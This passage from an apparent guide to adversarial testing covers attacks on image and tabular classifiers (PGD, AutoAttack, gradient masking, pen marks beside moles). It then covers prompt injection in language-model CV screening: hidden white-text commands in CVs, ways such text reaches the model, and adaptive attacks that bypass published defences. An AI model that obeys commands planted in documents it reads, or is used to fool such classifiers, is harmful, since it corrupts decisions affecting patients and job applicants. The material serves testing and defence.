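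### The attacker's problem

The lesion classifier computes a score $s(x)$ for a photograph $x$ and converts it into a probability of malignancy, $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$. For a photograph of a melanoma, the usual loss is $-\log p(x)$, which grows as the model becomes less confident that the mole is malignant. The attacker's general problem, to maximise the loss with a change $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$, then becomes:

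$$\max_{\delta}\; -\log p(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

Researchers usually write $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the brightness scale, which runs from 0 to 255. A limit of 4/255 lets each value move by up to four steps, or about 1.6% of the range, a change people can rarely see. Some tests instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squared parts). The same number means something different under each measure, so the test report has to give both the number and the measure.

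If the device's referral threshold is 10%, an attack that lowers the probability from 90% to 30% has failed, because the patient still sees a specialist. Standard tools would count this attack as a success, because they test whether the most likely class has changed, which for two classes means crossing 50%. The device maker therefore has to set the tool to the device's threshold.

An invented linear model shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a photograph, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by 4/255 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4, which is enough to reduce a probability of 82% to about 30%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only 0.006. Real networks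 are more complicated, but for the same reason a classifier that handles random noise well may still be easy to attack.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train more resistant ones. It works as follows:

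1. The software starts from the original photograph plus a small random change within the limit.
2. It calculates the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. It moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, or outside the brightness scale, the software moves it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
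5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often between 20 and 100 times, and may then start again from another random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big).$$

Suppose a pixel value is 120 and the attack can change it by at most four brightness levels, in steps of one. The random start might put the value at 118. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 124 after six rounds. A seventh round would take it to 125, so the projection returns it to 124. The attack adjusts the other 150,527 values at the same time.

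PGD can get stuck at a change that is better than similar changes but not the best available. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The final losses were very similar, so the researchers concluded that other gradient-based methods would probably not find much stronger attacks.

That conclusion was too optimistic for some models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. The tester chooses only the number of rounds, which makes it harder to weaken the attack through poor settings, by accident or on purpose.

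### Attacks that use only outputs

Without the gradient, a black-box tester needs a method that does not spend a separate query on every pixel value.

Some methods work by trial and error. Square Attack changes the colour of randomly placed squares in the image and keeps a change if it increases the loss. Evolutionary methods test a group of candidates in each round. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used one that generates 22 candidates at a time, tests them on the classifiers and shifts its next guesses towards those that did best. It runs for at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 candidates. They kept the search manageable by varying 130 numbers that control an image generator, instead of every pixel.

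These methods need the model's probabilities, but a finished lesion device might show only "refer" or "do not refer", which gives the attacker much less information. In that case, the attacker can start from a picture that the device labels "do not refer" and change it gradually towards the picture of the melanoma, keeping only the changes that leave the result at "do not refer". The attacker can also prepare the attack on a substitute model.

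Black-box attacks are useful even to a tester who has the model's parameters. They do not use gradients, so they can expose a defence that only disrupts the gradient calculation.

### Several attacks on the same images

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and the fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image. When they re-tested published models with AutoAttack, 13 models had accuracy under attack more than ten percentage points lower than reported.

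AutoAttack adds less to a PGD test when the model already resists PGD well. Reznik and colleagues list four strong image classifiers for which 100 rounds of PGD gave accuracies 1.6 to 4.3 points higher than AutoAttack did. A maker that ran only PGD on one of these models would have slightly overstated its resistance, but the error could be far larger for a model with a misleading defence.

The following example is invented. A tester runs two attacks on 1,000 photographs and checks which ones the lesion classifier still gets right.

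| Result | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 920 |
| Still correct under attack A | 610 |
| Still correct under attack B | 640 |
| Still correct under both attacks | 570 |

Robust accuracy is the share of all photographs that the model classifies correctly under every attack, here 570 of 1,000, or 57%. Testing with attack A alone would have given 61%, and with attack B alone 64%. Although B is the weaker attack, it causes errors on 40 photographs that A does not. An attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image, so averaging the two results would be misleading. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calculates its "ensemble accuracy" the same way, by taking the worst result for each image.

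The attack success rate is measured only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attacks. The classifier got 80 of the 1,000 photographs wrong before the attacks, so the tester leaves those out. The attacks made it get 350 of the other 920 wrong, a success rate of about 38%. A report that gives only the overall error rate under attack, 43%, combines the classifier's ordinary mistakes with those the attacks caused.

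AutoAttack does not work on the lesion classifier without changes. One of its losses divides by the difference between the highest and third-highest class scores, and the version in the standard set also uses the fourth. The lesion classifier has only two classes, so it has no third or fourth score. The tester can instead lower the malignancy score directly. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

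Leaving out parts of the test also affects the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the usual test images and omitted FAB, which had little effect on the models under study. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than the public ones. Even this small difference could decide whether a product passes if its result is close to the limit.

### Defences that hide the gradient

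A defence can make PGD fail without making the model any safer. For a melanoma, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x s.$$

If the model is so confident that the computer rounds $p$ to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the model's scores by 1,000. This would not change the most likely class for any photograph, manipulated or not, but PGD would find hardly any of the manipulated ones.

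Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published image classifier. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD was ineffective. They divided the classifier's scores by a constant, which left every classification the same, and PGD then measured the model's weakness much more accurately.

If a device rounds pixel values before classifying them, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero. The tester can use a smooth approximation of the rounding step to calculate gradients, but keep the real step when checking whether the attack works. If the device adds random noise, the gradient differs from run to run, so the tester can average it over many runs. These are adaptive attacks, because the tester designs them around a known defence.

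Results for the method in *MeanSparse* (2024) show how much the choice of attack can matter. The method suppresses small variations in the internal values of a model that already resists attacks. The table compares one model before and after this step, using results from the paper and from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant image classifiers.

| Test | Original model | With MeanSparse |
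|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 rounds | 76.36% | 78.21% |
| AutoAttack | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| Lowest known result, including adaptive attacks | 73.71% | 73.10% |

The extra step seemed to help under both standard tests, but the improvement disappeared when the attack included a smooth replacement for that step. The final difference of 0.6 points is small, so the step may not have made the model worse, though there is no sign that it made the model better.

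Other defences lost more accuracy. One model on RobustBench kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 64.20% when attacked with images prepared on a different model. Another model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the attackers gave Square Attack 30 attempts instead of one. Several models that their developers had presented as robust scored below 2%, hardly better than an undefended model.

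Talluri traces this problem back to Carlini and Wagner, who defeated defensive distillation with optimisation-based attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues got past seven defences from a single machine-learning conference by working around their hidden gradients. Tramèr and colleagues later observed that new adaptive attacks still defeated many defences, even after the defences' own developers had tried to design such attacks.

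A more recent case is diffusion purification, in which an image generator adds noise to a picture and then removes it, a process meant to remove the manipulation too. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found two mistakes in earlier tests, which had calculated the gradients incorrectly and sampled too few random runs. Once they corrected both mistakes, most of the apparent protection disappeared, even when the system took a majority vote over several purified copies.

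A tester can check for hidden gradients without knowing how a defence works. If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, or one large step does better than many small ones, the gradients are probably misleading. The tester can also raise $\varepsilon$ until the attack is allowed to turn any photograph plain grey. Accuracy should then fall to the level of guessing, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken. None of these checks can prove the test was strong enough, but they take little time, and an assessor could reasonably ask for all of them.

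### Automated testing tools

Anyone can download AutoAttack, and RobustBench's software library loads published models and test images in a few lines of code. General toolkits, such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, cover more kinds of attack. A device maker therefore does not need to write PGD from scratch, and a notified body could repeat a standard test with little effort if it had the model.

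Talluri's own toolkit, AUTO-ART, includes more than 50 attacks and a screening step that is about 30 times faster than a full attack. The research behind the screening step covered only convolutional networks, one family of image models, so it may not work for a lesion classifier built on a transformer. Talluri reports that the toolkit was right in 92% of the cases where it warned of hidden gradients. That figure does not show how many cases it missed, which matters more for safety. The toolkit also maps its results to the EU AI Act, but this does not make the results more reliable than the attacks used to produce them.

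Standard tools work poorly against unusual defences because somebody has to understand the defence and adapt the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language-model agents can do this work by giving them published defences for image classifiers and measuring how far they can reduce accuracy. According to Talluri's summary, the best agent broke 75% of the simplified exercises but only 13% of the real defences, while a stronger language model broke 54% and 21%. The agents had trouble with researchers' code, which is often messy. Agents have improved a lot since early 2025, so current ones would probably do better, but the gap suggests that results on tidy examples are a poor guide to how well an automated tester will work on real defences.

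### Adversarial training and its cost

The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the manipulated images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, usually with a few rounds of PGD. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting loss. With three rounds of PGD per image, each training step takes roughly four times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues also found that models need to be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

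The most robust classifiers on three standard benchmarks are still far from fully resistant to manipulated images. Two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contain thumbnail photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and the third, ImageNet, contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Benchmark | Limit per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
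| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

The ImageNet figure comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so it could be about three points too high or too low. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.12% for the top ImageNet model on RobustBench. That model uses MeanSparse, whose apparent gains on the CIFAR benchmarks disappeared under adaptive attacks, so its ImageNet score may also be too high.

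Progress on these benchmarks seems to have slowed. Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024, although developers may have stopped submitting models for other reasons. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images, which a medical device maker could not easily match. Tamponi and colleagues write that when a tester uses a weak attack, poor-quality training data can make adversarial training look more effective than it is.

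All of these scores depend heavily on the limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a training method that reached 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 but only 11% at 32/255. A maker that advertised "47% robust accuracy" without the limit would be omitting information essential to interpreting the score.

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with standard ones. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than standard models with the same architecture, with results ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Where an exact match was available, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. Some of the gap may come from differences in training methods,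 because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from other publications instead of retraining the models.

The lesion maker can't assume that its own classifier would lose 8.5 points, since telling two kinds of mole apart is a very different task from sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. But even a small loss could outweigh the benefit. Suppose a standard classifier detects 95% of melanomas in ordinary photographs and none in manipulated ones, while a robust version detects 92% and 60%. If $a$ is the share of melanoma photographs that somebody has manipulated, the robust version finds more melanomas only when

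$$0.92(1-a) + 0.60a > 0.95(1-a), \quad\text{or}\quad a > 4.8\%.$$

Adversarial training would save lives in this invented example only if attackers manipulated more than about one in 21 melanoma photographs. Attacks on such devices are probably much rarer. Protecting the image files and checking for marks on the skin would be a better first step, because neither makes the classifier worse for patients whose photographs haven't been manipulated.

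### Certified robustness

Certified robustness replaces the search for an attack with a mathematical proof. A certificate for a photograph guarantees that no change within a stated limit can alter its classification, even if the change comes from an attack nobody has thought of yet.

One method limits how much a model's score can change when its input changes. Suppose an image of a melanoma scores 2 points above the referral threshold, and the network's design guarantees that the score changes by at most 10 points per unit of distance between images. Altering the image by less than 0.2 units then cannot reverse the referral. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies this method to a vision transformer, a common type of image model.

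Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. The software makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each and takes the most common answer. For two classes, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p_A$ of all noisy copies would get the same answer, the result cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 99\%$, the distance is about 0.58. That sounds generous, but a change of this length spread evenly over the lesion photograph amounts to less than half a brightness step per pixel value. The tester also has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and the device may have to classify thousands of copies of every photograph.

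Provable guarantees can greatly reduce accuracy. The one model on RobustBench with a provable guarantee on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly and has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. It dates from 2020 and newer models may do better, but the leading model without a proof correctly classifies more than twice as many ordinary images. Researchers often limit this loss by certifying smaller changes. *LipShiFT*, for example, reports results for changes with a Euclidean length of 36/255. Changing every value in a CIFAR image by 8/255 produces a change about twelve times as long.

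Software errors can also undermine a proof. Talluri reports that He and colleagues found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. The maker should therefore give the program's name and version with each certificate, and should still run attacks. If an attack succeeds within the certified limit, the proof or the program contains an error.

A certificate could be useful for a small model with a few well-defined inputs. For the lesion device, obtaining one would reduce accuracy too much to be justified, because it would protect against changes that an attacker probably cannot make.

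### Whether pixel tests match real attacks

A pen mark next to a mole changes a small part of the image a lot, rather than the whole image slightly. Dark ink might lower a pixel value from 200 to 20, a drop of 180, which is 45 times the ImageNet limit of four brightness steps. A classifier could therefore have excellent robust accuracy at 4/255 and still fail because of a pen mark.

Even among digital attacks, a model that resists one kind of change may not resist another. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds, including rotations and shifts, and found that their worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points lower than their average robustness.

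A model that resists small changes may still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues created 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one that the first labelled a lion and the second a golden retriever. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The study's four classifiers agreed with individual people about half the time, no better than guessing, whereas the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

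That comparison is biased against the classifiers, because the researchers designed the pictures to make those models disagree. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to create the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The plan for the lesion device therefore still needs the dermatologist's check, even if the classifier has done well in every pixel test.

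To test physical marks, the tester can search for a mark that works in many different photographs. Write $m$ for the mark and $t$ for a set of conditions, such as the camera angle, lighting and distance. The search then becomes

$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f_\theta(t(x,m)),\,y)\big],$$

where $t(x,m)$ is the photograph of the marked skin under those conditions. The software simulates hundreds of such photographs and adjusts the mark to increase the average loss. It also has to avoid colours that a printer or pen cannot produce. The tester then prints the best marks and photographs them with the real device, because simulations leave out details such as glare on wet ink.

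A few numbers can describe a simple pen line's position, length, width and colour, so the tester can search these directly on the finished device without gradients. Printed patterns have many more possible designs and may fool the classifier more reliably, but they look stranger. A nurse would probably ask about a colourful sticker next to a mole, but may not notice a short pen line.

Evidence from medical imaging supports testing for both pixel changes and marks on the skin. Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that small pixel changes could make a classifier call a harmless mole malignant. The same year, Winkler and colleagues found that a commercial skin-cancer classifier called many more harmless moles malignant when there were surgical pen marks beside them, though nobody had intended the marks as an attack. Both studies found false alarms, so they are not direct evidence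 that a similar mark could hide a melanoma on another device. But they make it hard for a maker to argue that marks on the skin are an unrealistic risk.

### Data in tables

Many high-risk systems classify rows in a table. A bank's credit-scoring model, for example, might use an applicant's age, income, past defaults, occupation, living costs and reason for the loan. A single limit $\varepsilon$ makes little sense here, because changing age by one year is not comparable to changing income by one euro.

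A loan applicant who tries to fool a credit-scoring model can't alter every field. The bank knows the applicant's age from an identity document and past defaults from a credit register, but the applicant can lie about living costs or the reason for the loan if nobody checks. An unrestricted PGD attack might make the applicant four years younger or give them 1.6 children, and its success rate would not measure how often real applicants could fool the model.

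The tester should first list the fields an applicant can falsify, the values each can take, and rules for fields that depend on each other. For example, if the form asks for both yearly and monthly income, the figures have to match. The search then covers only applications the bank would accept as complete and plausible. Many models for tables consist of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Their gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the tester needs a black-box method.

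Sometimes the tester can try every possible manipulation. If applicants can falsify their occupation (30 options), the reason for the loan (8) and their living costs (20 bands), there are 4,800 combinations. Testing all of them for 500 rejected applicants takes 2.4 million runs, which a small model can complete quickly. The result is exact for those applicants and fields, so if no combination turns a rejection into an approval, no other attack on the same fields could do so.

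The bank also has to decide which changes count as manipulation. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan and gets it has responded sensibly to the bank's rules, while one who invents a different occupation has deceived the bank. Both appear in the software only as a changed field, so the test plan has to state which changes would be false.

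## Testing systems built on language models

A loan applicant who gives a false occupation changes one field in the input to the bank's model. A CV-screening tool, however, passes the whole CV to a language model as text, and the model may treat part of that text as an instruction. Testers therefore have to check how the tool handles planted instructions as well as false facts.

The methods for testing image classifiers are only partly useful for language models. A tester can make a pixel 1.6% brighter but can't change a word by 1.6%, so the small limit $\varepsilon$ on changes to an image has no obvious equivalent for text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable and generally recommends searching directly for text that works.

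### How hidden text becomes an instruction

The PDF reader picks up white text because it normally keeps the characters and discards their colour, size and position. Developers train language models to carry out requests in their input, and a request in a CV can look much like one in the scoring instructions.

Many programming interfaces let a company label its own instructions separately from other text, and developers train models to give those instructions priority. This training makes a model less likely to follow instructions planted in the other text, but no fixed rule prevents it from following them.

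According to *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), an open-source defence and test set for CV screening, the attack requires only that some of the applicant's text end up in the part of the input that the model treats as instructions. Hiding the text just keeps recruiters from noticing it.

### Finding every way in

Testing starts with listing the places where outside text can enter the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses a language model at several stages, including reading the CV, scoring the applicant and producing the shortlist. In such a pipeline, text that enters at one stage can reach the next.

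| Way in | What to check |
|---|---|
| Visible text | Small or pale print that a recruiter would overlook |
| Hidden text | White or tiny text, and text outside the page or behind an image |
| File properties | Title, author and keyword fields |
| Unusual characters | Invisible characters, and foreign letters that look like Latin ones |
| Pictures | Text inside a photo or scanned certificate, if the tool reads images |
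| Application form | Free-text answers and the file name |
| Linked pages | The applicant's website, if the tool opens links |
| Job description | Passages that the employer's staff copied from elsewhere |
| Earlier model output | A summary that one model call produces and another processes |

Testers can find out which of these places let text reach the model without attacking the system. They put a different harmless code word in each place, submit the CV and check the logs to see which code words reached the model. An instruction in any of those places could reach it too. Text in the other places doesn't get through with this version of the PDF reader.

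### Measuring a changed ranking

Barach compares each CV containing planted text with the same CV without it. An attack counts as successful if the model follows the planted command, the applicant's score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict improves to the best category. The plan for the CV tool counts an attack as successful only if it lifts an applicant into the top ten. Following a planted command shouldn't count on its own, since a command that leaves the ranking unchanged harms nobody.

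The test then runs as follows:

1. Testers write a CV and make a copy that differs only in the planted text.
2. They make another copy with the same amount of harmless hidden text, such as a paragraph about the weather. If this copy also moves in the ranking, the command may not be what caused the change.
3. They submit each version through the normal upload page, for the same job and against the same other applicants in the same order.
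4. They record the ranking and the text that reached the model, which shows whether a failed attack got past the filter.
5. They repeat every version several times and compare the results.

Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can score the same CV differently each time. If a tool ranked ten equally good applicants at random, any one of them would rank higher on the second run than on the first 45% of the time. A tester who counted every rise as a success would then report a 45% success rate for planted text that had no effect. Running the clean CV repeatedly shows how much its rank changes by chance.

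CVs near the cut-off need the most runs. If a borderline CV reaches the top ten in 20 of 100 clean runs and in 26 of 100 runs with the planted line, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times 0.80 + 0.26\times 0.74}{100}} \approx 0.06.$$

The gap of six percentage points is no larger than the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error would fall to about two percentage points, and the same gap would be good evidence that the line works.

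The pass mark is easier to apply to CVs that rank far below tenth place in every clean run, because chance alone will rarely lift one of them into the top ten. Testers can report borderline CVs separately. Repeated runs of one pair don't count as extra trials towards the 473 in the plan, because they all use the same CV and job.

### What experiments with CVs have found

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, used matched comparisons of this kind. They asked a model to rank ten invented CVs against a job description for an IT support specialist. They then added one sentence to one CV and repeated the ranking, in 100 rounds with the CVs in random order. The added sentence gave no new qualification. It was either general praise of the applicant or a command to rank the applicant first.

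In one set of tests, all ten applicants had five years' experience. In the other, half had five years' experience and half had ten. The table shows the average number of places gained and the share of rounds in which the applicant rose.

| Applicant and added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal applicants, praise | 4.2 places, 86% | 0.6 places, 7% |
| Equal applicants, command | 4.1 places, 85% | 2.4 places, 60% |
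| Less experienced applicant in a mixed group, praise | 3.0 places, 41% | No gain, 7% |
| Less experienced applicant in a mixed group, command | 6.5 places, 93% | 2.6 places, 46% |

Baxi and colleagues write that weaker applicants could "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems to understate the command's effect on DeepSeek. If the five less experienced applicants normally take places six to ten, their average place is eighth, and a gain of 6.5 places would usually put the manipulated CV first or second.

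Among equal applicants, the trick's benefit with DeepSeek also fell to almost nothing once about 80% of the CVs contained the sentence, but far fewer real applicants use it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Duke University count. Commands made up 9.5% of the cases of hidden text in the more recent of its two collections and 4.3% in the other. That comes to about 140 CVs with commands, or one in 1,400, so the realistic test is the one with a single manipulated CV in each group.

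Baxi and colleagues tested two models with one prompt, without a PDF reader, a filter or a recruiter. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. The sizes of the effects therefore don't carry over to the CV tool. The result for praise probably matters more to the seller, because it shows that a sentence can change a ranking without instructing the model.

In the real CVs that Zhang and colleagues studied, most of the hidden commands combined several simple tricks, and none used the meaningless strings of characters that optimisation software tends to produce. Testers should therefore start with commands that ordinary people would write. The study did not measure whether any of the CVs rose in a ranking.

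### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A seller's report that almost no known injection texts from a downloaded list worked can be weak evidence that a system is secure. Nasr and colleagues showed this by attacking 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking with methods adapted to each one. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

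The automated search works in a loop. A language model proposes variations of an attack, the software tries them on the target and scores the results, and the best variations become the starting point for the next round. In another method, the software also retrains the attacking model on its successful attacks. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success with fixed attacks | Success with automated adaptive attacks |
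|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers show the model which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The system repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model to ignore planted commands | 2% | 96% |

Four filters that scan text for attacks did little better. The adaptive search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

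These tests covered models with added defences, mostly on research benchmarks such as simulated office tasks. The attackers had large computing budgets and, when searching for ways past the filters, could use each filter's confidence score. An applicant gets no such feedback from the CV tool and usually learns only whether they got an interview. These results therefore don't justify predicting that 95% of hidden commands will succeed in hiring. But testers of the CV tool should likewise know which defences it uses and focus their search on getting around them.

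People should do some of the testing. The human participants together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. This suggests that testing with software alone would miss attacks. It doesn't show that a typical contractor would beat the software, because it compares hundreds of people with one program.

Nasr and colleagues also warn that models used as automatic graders can be unreliable, because an attack may fool the grader too. Tests of the CV tool largely avoid this problem, since a simple program can check whether an applicant moved into the top ten.

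### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a much larger contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted it, and sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents used 22 models in 44 simulated settings.

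More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model repeatedly. Indirect injection, the kind that affects the CV tool, had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. These averages are calculated by user session, whereas dividing all successes by all attempts gives a rate of about 3.4%. This difference is another reason to state what a percentage measures.

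The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results show how well successful attacks work across models and are a poor guide to how often an average attempt would succeed.

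A later contest focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

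Both contests tested models inside simulated products, so their attack success rates don't apply to the CV tool. In the later one, participants could see the conversation leading up to their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat that contest's rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An applicant doesn't know the scoring instructions but needs only a better score, which may be easier to achieve than triggering a forbidden action.

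Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The first result rests on only 44 attacks, but it gives testers good reason to develop attacks on the most resistant model they can use and then try them on the tool.

### Why a low rate can mislead

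Suppose each hidden command has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

Thirty-five attempts give a better-than-even chance of at least one success. An applicant who sends one CV for one job still has a 2% chance. The 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts matters to an employer that receives 100 CVs with commands, or to an applicant who sends the same manipulated CV to 100 employers that use the tool.

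Real attempts are often not independent. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's capabilities and safety tests, contain measurements for repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's figures on a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for two 2026 models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on a benchmark of indirect injections. The table compares the measured rates with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

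| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost everything. If a hidden command works 20% of the time for one type of job in ten and never for the other nine, the average is still 2%. But 100 attempts on each type would almost certainly succeed at least once for the vulnerable type and never for the others, so attacks would succeed for only about 10% of types, instead of the 87% expected if all types were equally vulnerable.

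Testers should report the number of jobs or scenarios in which they broke the system, as well as the average success rate of their attacks. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

### What a system card says about a product

Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer in the comparison, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results warrant some caution because Anthropic published the comparison and Opus 5 is its own product.

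A product's safeguards can considerably change its test results. VentureBeat reports that the Opus 4.8 system card gives separate figures for different uses. In a coding environment, an automated adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and in 2.09% with them. A company that pays to use the model without those safeguards can't claim the lower figure.

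According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is closer to a test of a complete system because it concerns Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were a random sample, we could say with 95% confidence that at most about 2.3% of such scenarios are vulnerable. The same article cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

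None of these tests measured whether a hidden line can improve an applicant's ranking. An agent that refuses to send a stranger the user's emails might still give a few extra points to a CV with a hidden line. The seller of the CV tool can use system cards to choose a model, and can reasonably prefer one with a rate of 2% over one with 20%. The seller still has to run its own test before claiming that the tool meets the 1% limit.

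### What each defence can stop

Limiting permissions works well for agents, because a model that can't send emails can't leak data by email. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes another defence, Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks where information came from to block indirect injection in agents. These defences help the CV tool less, because the attacker wants a high score and the model has to be able to give one. But the seller can score each CV in a separate model call, so that a planted sentence can affect only that applicant's score. Baxi and colleagues put all ten CVs into one prompt, where a planted sentence could affect how the model compared the applicant with the others.

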